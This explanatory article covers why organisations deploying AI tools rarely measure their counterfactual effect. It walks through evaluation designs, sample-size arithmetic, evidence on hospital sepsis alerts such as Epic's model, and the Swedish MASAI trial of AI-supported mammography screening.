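# Why organisations that deploy AI rarely measure what difference it makes

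## What it means to measure an AI tool's effect, and how often it is done

Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to identify patients at risk, police forces use them to find faces in a crowd, schools to tutor pupils, and companies to draft text and write software. An organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer, whether or not it also built the system. Deployers tend to know how accurate a tool is, how many people use it and whether those people like it, but they seldom know what would have happened without it.

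An AI tool's counterfactual effectiveness is the difference between the outcome with the tool and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without it. This difference is hard to measure, and deployers' incentives do not encourage them to try.

The problem affects safeguards as well as tools meant to save time or lives. Safeguards are measures AI companies use that are meant to stop an AI system from causing or helping to cause harm. Whether a safeguard prevents harm is the same kind of question as whether a hospital alert prevents deaths, and medicine has had far more practice at answering such questions.

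### Four questions about one alert

Suppose a hospital installs an alert on its wards. Software uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure and blood tests to estimate the patient's risk of dying during the stay, and pages a nurse when the risk passes a set threshold. The hospital's managers might want to know whether the alert is accurate, whether staff use it, whether fewer patients died after it was installed, and whether the alert caused any fall in deaths.

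Accuracy is the easiest to check. An analyst runs the software on old records and calculates what share of the patients who died it would have flagged (its sensitivity) and what share of the survivors it would not have flagged (its specificity). Software can score high on both and still not help patients, because nurses may already have been watching everyone it flags, or the flagged patients may be beyond help. Once the software is in use, if an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, that patient is recorded as a survivor and the alert counts as a false alarm. Useful software can therefore look less accurate on the wards than it did on the old records.

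Use is also easy to count, because the hospital's computers log it. Managers can report that nurses answered 4,000 pages last month, and how fast. These are proxy measures, easily counted figures that people report in place of the outcome that matters. A page helps a patient only if it leads the nurse to do something that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and the logs don't record what the nurse would have done without the page.

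To learn whether outcomes changed, the hospital needs a baseline, which is a record of outcomes from before the tool arrived. Suppose 10% of patients died in the year before the alert and 9% in the year after. The comparison is useful, but the fall could also be due to a mild winter, the arrival of two good consultants, or the hospital starting to send its sickest patients elsewhere. Deciding how much of the fall the alert caused is attribution, and it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the death rate would have been without the alert. Deployers can measure accuracy, use and change over time without one, which largely explains why they have figures for them.

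### The outcome nobody sees

Write Y(with tool) for what happens to a patient if the alert is running and Y(without tool) for what happens to the same patient if it is not. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient lives. Then

effect for one patient = Y(with tool) − Y(without tool)

An effect of −1 means the alert saved the patient, 0 means it made no difference, and +1 means it killed the patient, perhaps by prompting a needless treatment that went wrong. Each patient goes through the stay once, either with the alert or without it, so the hospital sees only one of the two outcomes. Better record-keeping cannot supply the other outcome, because it never happened.

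Averages offer a way out. The average effect over many patients equals the average of Y(with tool) minus the average of Y(without tool), and different people can supply the two averages. Patients without the alert form a comparison group, and their death rate stands in for the rate that the alert's patients would have had without it. The substitution works only if the two groups would have fared alike had neither had the alert. If they would not, the comparison contains an error called selection bias:

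observed difference = average effect on those with the tool + selection bias

Selection bias here is the death rate that the tool's patients would have had without it, minus the death rate of the comparison group. It can be larger than the tool's effect. For example, the hospital might switch the alert on only in its sickest wards, where 12% of patients then die, against 8% on the other wards. Without the alert, 13% would have died on the sickest wards. The alert has cut the death rate there by one percentage point, but the selection bias is 13 − 8 = 5 points, so the observed difference is −1 + 5 = +4 points. A manager who compared the wards would conclude that the alert increases deaths.

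### Four ways to get a comparison

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. If an ethics committee agrees, the hospital might let the software page nurses about a random half of its high-risk patients but not about the rest. A random draw takes no account of age, illness or ward, so selection bias is zero on average, and any later difference in deaths is the alert's effect plus luck. The design assumes that the tool does not affect the comparison group. If a page about one patient makes a nurse watch comparison patients more closely too, they get some of the benefit and the trial understates the effect. Software suits this design better than most purchases. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), a companion to the Treasury's handbook on evaluation, points out that an evaluator can often control who has access to a digital tool and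 when. Where everyone must have access, the guidance suggests randomising encouragement or training instead.

A staggered roll-out gives everyone the tool, but at different times. Ten wards might get the alert one month apart, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the hospital picks the order at random, this is a randomised trial of timing. If managers choose the order, the analyst has to assume that their choice was unrelated to how deaths were about to change, which is doubtful if the keenest wards go first. The analyst must also adjust for the calendar month, since more wards have the alert in later months and deaths may be falling everywhere for other reasons. The comparison group disappears when the last ward joins, so this design cannot measure effects that take years to appear. An AI tool may also change during the roll-out, in which case the first and last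 wards will have tested different versions.

Difference-in-differences is a quasi-experiment, a study that estimates an effect without random assignment. The analyst takes the change in an outcome where the hospital used the tool and subtracts the change over the same period where it did not. Suppose the death rate fell from 10% to 8.5% on the wards with the alert and from 10.5% to 9.5% on the wards without it. The changes are −1.5 and −1.0 percentage points, so the estimated effect is −0.5 points. The two sets of wards can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the alert both would have changed by the same amount. An analyst can check whether their death rates moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. The method also can't be used if the hospital has no data from before the alert was introduced.

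A plain before-and-after comparison has no comparison group. It uses the baseline as the counterfactual, which assumes that the death rate would not have changed without the alert. In the example above, it attributes the whole 1.5 points to the alert, three times the difference-in-differences estimate. It is especially untrustworthy because organisations often buy a tool after a bad year, and ordinary years tend to follow bad ones whatever they buy. New software also tends to arrive with new training, staff and procedures, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the software's.

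Another quasi-experiment, called a regression discontinuity, suits an alert triggered by a risk score. It compares patients just above the threshold, who trigger a page, with patients just below it, who do not but are almost equally ill. This gives the alert's effect on borderline patients, provided that nothing else changes at that score. A hospital that has already switched the alert on everywhere could still make this comparison with its existing records.

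In any evaluation design, the measured effect depends on what the comparison group had. Wards without the new alert usually have some other way of spotting patients who are getting worse, which may be an older paper score or an experienced sister who does the rounds twice a night. Staffing matters too, and an alert that saves nobody in a well-staffed hospital might save many in a badly staffed one. The UK guidance therefore recommends that evaluators write down what usual practice was before the tool arrives.

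### How many patients it takes

A comparison free of bias can still be too small. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. To compare two proportions, such as death rates p1 and p2, each group then needs about

n per group ≈ 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

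The formula follows from how much death rates vary by chance. With n patients in each group, the gap between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) equal to the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n. At the 5% level, an observed gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to be significant four times out of five, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total, and 2.8 squared is 7.84.

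If an alert lowers deaths from 10% to 9%, the bracket is 0.0900 + 0.0819 = 0.1719 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 13,500 patients per group, or 27,000 in total. Detecting an effect half as large (10% to 9.5%) takes roughly four times as many patients, about 55,000 per group, because the difference is squared. Detecting a halving of deaths to 5% would take only about 430 per group.

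These numbers almost rule out a trial at a single hospital. If the alert covers 5,000 patients a year, a trial of 27,000 would take more than five years, and the vendor will have replaced the software by then. A one-year trial with 2,500 patients in each group has only about a 23% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%. The smallest fall it could detect with 80% power is about 2.25 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of all deaths. Yet a fall of one point among 5,000 patients would save 50 lives a year. An organisation can therefore fail to detect an effect that matters a great deal, and a small trial that finds no effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

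Randomising wards instead of patients, the usual remedy for leakage, requires an even larger sample. Patients on one ward share nurses and ward routines, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. Statisticians therefore multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 500 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 6, which raises the required sample from 13,500 patients to roughly 81,000.

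Good baseline data on each patient can somewhat reduce the number of patients a trial needs, and several hospitals can pool their patients. A trial can also use a more common outcome. If the alert raises the share of patients treated within an hour from 50% to 55%, a trial needs only about 1,600 patients per group, which one hospital could enrol in a year. That trial would measure the alert's effect on treatment speed against a real counterfactual, but the hospital would still be assuming that faster treatment saves lives.

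### What hospitals and firms report

National figures exist on what American hospitals check about the AI they deploy. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, runs a yearly survey on information technology with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health technology office, uses the survey's results. It found that 66% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Predictive AI here means software that sorts individuals or gives them a risk score, as the imagined alert does.

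Hospitals have since widely adopted another kind of AI, generative AI, which produces text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025 and about 77% used generative AI, most commonly to write up consultation notes from recordings.

Checking has been patchier. University of Minnesota researchers analysed the 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, the university's account of the study). A biased model, in this sense, works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Chang and colleagues give much higher figures for the same year, 80% and 73%, seemingly because they include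 hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. When they count only hospitals that checked most or all, the shares drop to 63% and 44%.

| Check on predictive AI, as reported by hospitals that use it (Chang and colleagues) | Most or all models, 2023 | Any models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
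| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% |

The improvement between the two years was real, but it came mostly from hospitals that already checked some of their models and moved on to checking most of them. Hardly any hospitals started checking for the first time. Hospitals tend to carry out either all of the checks or none. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that in 2024 about 47% of hospitals using predictive models carried out all three checks on most or all of them, and 33% carried out none. Money and staff probably explain much of this. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 76% checked most or all of their models for accuracy, against 41% of independent ones. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals surveyed replied. The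 analysts weighted the answers for characteristics such as size and ownership, but they could not adjust for the possibility that more diligent hospitals were more likely to reply.

None of these checks measures the tool's effect. Accuracy and bias are properties of the predictions, and a hospital can establish both without knowing whether any patient did better. Monitoring might include effects on patients, so the survey's wording matters. In 2024 the American Hospital Association (AHA) used the phrase "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" without elaboration. In the AHA's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the item also covered monitoring "of accuracy, bias or impact". The American Hospital Association (2026) kept that wording in its latest form.

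Because of the "or", a hospital that recalculates its alert's sensitivity every quarter gives the same answer as one that has run a randomised trial on deaths. The AHA does not define impact, and it does not ask about patients' outcomes under AI or about comparison groups. The 2026 form had room for such questions, since it added new ones on whether the hospital routinely uses an algorithm for sepsis, falls, bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs. The surveys therefore show how many hospitals have an alert and how many have tested its predictions, but not how many know what it does for patients. That share might be respectable, though nothing in the surveys suggests it. Researchers in education have counted the causal studies of AI tools, but the AHA's data do not allow such a count for hospitals. In government, the UK guidance acknowledges that few impact evaluations of AI exist and attributes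 this to the technology's novelty.

Surveys that ask firms about the effects of AI rely on the firms' own reports. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone in early 2025. Of those using AI, 75% said it had improved their workforce's productivity. The department warns that such self-reported figures may not give an accurate picture of real impacts, and the survey's results support that warning. When asked a similar question, 56% of firms using AI reported a rise in employees' overall productivity since adopting it, 19 points fewer, and 35% reported no change. On revenue, which a firm can check in its accounts, 77% reported no change and 12% an increase.

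Flat revenue does not refute the productivity claims, since a firm may take its gains as shorter hours or lower costs. But asking firms what has happened since adoption gives at best a before-and-after comparison, and the person answering the telephone survey may be making it from memory. ONS, the UK's statistics office, asks firms directly what impact AI has had on their headcount. In June 2026, among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. To answer correctly, a manager would have to know how many people the firm would employ today if it had never adopted AI.

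## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Many American hospitals already run an alert for sepsis much like the one imagined above. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids do more good the earlier they start, but early sepsis is easy to mistake for something else, and doctors are often sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.

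The most common of these alerts comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a university institute's account of research on the alert, 56% of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. The company released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe it as a penalised logistic regression, which is a formula of this kind:

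z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an item in the patient's record, such as age, pulse, a blood test or a drug order, and each b is a weight. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Epic developed the formula using records from three health systems. It produces a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital picks, which Epic suggested should be between 5 and 8. The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already suspect of having an infection.

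The model came inside record software that hospitals had already installed. That software held the patient data and could show the alert on a screen that nurses and doctors used all day. Hundreds of hospitals switched the model on, which took much less effort than bringing in a separate product. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and which a health system can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running that version and more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

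### The Michigan validation

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published the test that made the first version of Epic's model famous. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

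At Michigan's threshold of 6, the software raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases, about one for every eight stays with an alert, and missed the other 1,709 (67%).

Epic objected to the threshold, arguing in a statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms and suit ward doctors and nurses better. It would, but it would also raise the share of missed cases above 67%, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

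The Michigan researchers found that 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the software caught received antibiotics in good time anyway. The other 183 might have benefited from an alert, which amounts to one patient for every 38 alerts. The study cannot show whether alerts would have got antibiotics to those patients sooner or saved any of their lives, because it compared scores with diagnoses and included no patients whose care differed because of an alert. A poor predictor might still save lives if it catches a few patients whom everyone else has missed and staff have time to check the others it flags.

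Yasir Tarabichi, who led a study of the same model at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, raised this objection at the time. He told the infectious-disease news site Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that the Michigan study examined how the model does, when the question should have been "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" He was right about the question, but that doesn't show that the answer is yes, and being wrong seven times out of eight makes it harder for the model to help.

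### When sepsis begins

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from defining sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over definition and timing.

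An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis can still count as early if it is timed against the formal criteria for sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The software's score jumps at 12:15 because antibiotics are among its inputs, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00. Measured against those criteria, the software gave nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the score jumped.

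Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 stays at Michigan to test how much the model's accuracy depended on scores produced after clinicians already suspected sepsis. When they included every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. When they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they kept only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model caught only 20% of cases. Such signs included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps gauge how ill the patient is). In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these signs appeared before the patient met the criteria. Early scores also rest on less information, which may explain part of the fall. Still, most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after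 clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

The second version does better here. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in New England, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Discarding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference to its accuracy. But under one definition of sepsis, accuracy fell when they discarded scores from after the first lactate order, with the area under the curve dropping from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate test was also the most common first sign at Michigan that doctors suspected sepsis, so the newer model's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

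The same study judged one set of scores against three official definitions.

| Definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) | Main use | Cases | Area under the curve | Median time from arrival to onset | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 5.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours |

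The number of cases more than doubles from the smallest count to the largest, although the patients and the software are the same in every row. The death rate also depends on the definition. Of the patients with sepsis under SEP-1, 21.9% died in hospital, compared with 18.7% under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second in the month it turned on its alert could report a three-point fall in sepsis mortality without having treated anyone differently.

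### How a useful alert comes to look worse

As in the imagined hospital, an alert that leads to successful treatment can count as a false alarm. For example, a patient's score might pass the threshold one morning, prompting a nurse to call a doctor, who finds a chest infection and starts antibiotics. Without the alert, the patient's organs would have begun to fail that evening. Instead, the patient goes home three days later, never having met the criteria for sepsis. An analyst who reviews the records the next year finds an alert with no sepsis after it. The record would look the same if the software had flagged the patient by mistake and a cautious doctor had given unnecessary antibiotics.

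An invented example illustrates the effect on a whole hospital. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis if staff don't see the alerts. The software flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. When staff do see the alerts, early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 60.

| Invented example, 1,000 patients | Alerts hidden from staff | Alerts shown to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then developed sepsis | 60 | 30 |
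| Flagged, no sepsis ("false alarms") | 140 | 170 |
| Not flagged, developed sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | 60% | 43% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 30% | 15% |
| Deaths, if one in five with sepsis dies | 20 | 14 |

When staff act on the alerts, six more patients live, but both measures of accuracy get worse. If the staff had ignored every alert, the figures would have stayed as they are in the left-hand column, so the useless alert would have looked better than the useful one. An alert that allowed doctors to prevent sepsis in all 60 patients would have a sensitivity of zero.

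Hospitals that monitor their tools carefully face this problem most directly. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that uses a neural network. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report that they checked its sensitivity and its share of correct alerts every two weeks and planned to retrain it if either fell too low. Neither did, but a rule like that could trigger retraining for a very successful model as well as a broken one, and the retraining data would contain rescued patients labelled as never having been in danger.

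Alerts can also cause the opposite error. Under Sepsis-3, an analyst counts a suspected infection when a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. If the patient also has poor kidney function for an unrelated reason, such as dehydration, the record may then show sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Suppose this happened to 30 of the 140 patients whom the software wrongly flagged in the example. The hospital would again record 100 cases of sepsis, and the software would again have flagged 60 of them. Every accuracy figure would return to its original value, even though 30 doubtful cases had replaced 30 real ones.

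Wong, Currey and colleagues faced this problem when they tested Epic's second version on 227,091 visits at four health systems where it was already live. They found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, well above the first version's results at every site, though only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct at a setting that caught 60% of cases. They warn that the alerts may have changed when doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, which would inflate these figures, and that the problem has no standard solution. They offer as reassurance that the hospitals had used the old alert before, so the change was modest, and that recorded sepsis rates did not change. The second point is weaker than it sounds, since two cancelling errors would also produce a steady rate. They write that testing both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

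### Studies of what happened to patients

Comparing the outcomes of patients with and without the alert avoids these problems, but researchers seldom do it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a systematic review covering emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts examined clinical outcomes as well as accuracy.

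MetroHealth used software it already had to measure the effect of its sepsis alerts, in a randomised trial in its emergency department from August to December 2019. For the comparison group, the software logged each alert without showing it to staff. Contagion reports that the 285 patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 in the comparison group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

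This is encouraging but limited evidence for Epic's first version, which did badly at Michigan. Hospital Healthcare Europe adds that deaths in hospital did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.086). That proves little, because a trial with some 300 patients in each group could reliably detect only something like a fall from 10% to 4%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the hospital paired the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, which may explain some of the speed. The review also describes all 598 patients as having sepsis. If the researchers identified sepsis from records made after patients were randomly assigned, the alert could have influenced who was included in the analysis, and random assignment would no longer ensure that the groups were comparable.

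A Thai hospital tested a different machine-learning alert in a trial that randomised groups of patients. According to the same review, 68.4% of the 256 patients with the alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the 318 without it. The median wait was only slightly shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes rather than 50, but a hospital that is already quick has little room to improve.

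Most of the more dramatic results come from comparisons over time. At a 746-bed Prisma Health hospital in South Carolina, the first version of Epic's sepsis model ran in the background before staff could see its alerts. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared the periods before and after staff could see them, which together covered 11,512 stays. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds of death were 44% lower.

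The silent period gives this study a better baseline than most, since the same software scored patients before and after alerts began. The study's weakness is that the researchers identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital running a campaign against sepsis tends to notice milder cases and code them as sepsis. Suppose that 24 of 100 coded patients die in the first period. In the second, 24 die again, but staff also code 50 patients with mild cases, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 24% to 16%, although nobody has been saved. That would be an extreme amount of extra coding, and adjustment should remove some of the distortion, but the example reproduces almost all of the Prisma result. Cull and colleagues themselves present the study as a source of hypotheses that need a more rigorous test.

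In the COMPOSER study, Boussina and colleagues followed 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments, 5,065 of them in the 705 days before the alert went live and 1,152 in the 145 days after. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, a difference small enough to be chance. But the "after" period ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, so the researchers fitted a model to the earlier data, adjusting for season, age, severity of illness, Covid and crowding. The model forecast that mortality without the alert would have been 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. Compared with that forecast, the alert cut mortality by 1.9 percentage points and saved 22 patients in five months.

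More than half of the 1.9 points, then, is a forecast rise in deaths that did not occur. The forecast may well be right, but the result depends on it, because both departments got the alert on the same day and left no comparison group to check it against. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The launch also followed about six months of preparation, including training that may have improved care. The study counted only patients who ended up with sepsis, so it left out patients whom an alert had saved from developing it and those who received antibiotics they did not need.

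*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids that last problem by including all inpatients. Its researchers compared 86,884 stays in one health system from before clinicians could see the scores from Epic's model with 14,254 stays from the four months afterwards. They, too, used earlier data to forecast what would have happened if the scores had stayed hidden. Mortality was 1.21%, against a forecast of 1.82%, and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics, against a forecast of 47.0%.

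The size of this effect is the best reason to doubt it. Deaths among all inpatients were a third lower than forecast. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths, so an alert that worked only through sepsis would have had to prevent nearly all of them. No other study of these alerts suggests an effect close to that. More likely, the later patients were less ill in ways the forecast did not capture, or something else in the hospitals improved. The later period also ended on 26 December, before most of the winter. None of this rules out a real benefit, but the study does not show how much of the 0.61 points was due to the alert.

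The largest of these studies concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which a Johns Hopkins University team developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics, and found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. Because all of these patients had an alert, the study could only compare confirmed alerts with unconfirmed ones. Staff may have confirmed alerts most readily in textbook cases or on well-staffed shifts. Even if the researchers' adjustments fully removed that selection bias, the result would measure the value of responding to an alert. A hospital deciding whether to install the system also needs to know what its staff would have done without an alert.

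How often staff respond to sepsis alerts varies widely between hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. In San Diego, nurses answered about 94% of COMPOSER's alerts. An effect measured in San Diego may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect in a hospital where most alerts go unacknowledged.

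*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found a 19% lower risk of dying with an alert system (95% interval 9% to 29%), but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. Pooling reduces the error that comes from small samples, but not errors that the studies share. For example, if alerts lead staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the recorded death rate from sepsis falls in every hospital where this happens, even if no more patients survive.

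## AI reading of mammograms in Sweden

In April 2021, researchers in southern Sweden began a trial of AI software that helps radiologists look for breast cancer. The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled more than 100,000 people and randomly assigned them to screening with or without the AI. Hardly any hospital has tested its sepsis alert this way. MASAI's final results came out in January 2026.

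### The second reader

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one, and the clinic recalls the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. European guidelines recommend this double reading, although the second reader finds few extra cancers. The pooled estimate is 0.44 per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings, as cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and safely dropping most second readings would free a lot of their time.

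Some cancers get past both readers, and others grow after the scan. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening and the next round. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. When researchers look back at the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of these cases. The interval cancer rate is a better test of a reading method than the number of cancers detected, because a clinic can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

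MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and the clinic sent scans scoring 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one. On scans scoring 8 or more, it also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched on these marks after looking at the scan without them. Radiologists also saw the risk scores, which the researchers hoped would bias them usefully by making them slower to recall women with low-risk scans and more careful with high-risk ones. The trial tested the marks, scores and sorting together, so it can't separate their effects.

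Radiologists kept the final decision and often overruled the software. The researchers told them to recall every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women.

### A trial designed to rule out harm

The clinic's image archive assigned each scan to a group at random after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group it was in. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. Of 106,106 women who came for screening, only 172 opted out, and the archive randomised the other 105,934 between April 2021 and December 2022. When the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual, but the researchers still counted the woman in the AI group. They therefore measured the effect of adopting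 the system, including its failures.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Most trials ask whether a new method is better than the old one, but a non-inferiority trial asks whether it is worse by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing missed cancers against the readings saved. The test uses the ratio

R = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate with double reading

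and the AI passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R is below 1.20. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against the usual 5. It was 6.1.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the interval cancer counts.

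| MASAI results (Hernström and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues; Lund University) | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
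| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Nobody timed the radiologists, so the hours saved can only be estimated from the number of readings. Doing 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours at 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume.

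### "No worse" and "12% fewer"

Lund University's announcement led with fewer missed cancers and gave the fall in interval cancers as 12%. That is the trial's best single estimate, but it rests on a difference of 11 women. The ratio R was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Given the comparison group's 93 interval cancers, that range is equivalent to about 61 to 110 in the AI group. The 20% margin is equivalent to 112. The researchers could therefore rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, as they had set out to do, but not that the AI made no difference or caused a slight increase. If the AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

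By the formula given earlier for comparing two proportions, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have 80% power to detect a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. That is over ten times as many as MASAI had. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes Gommers and colleagues as writing that MASAI "was not powered to show superiority".

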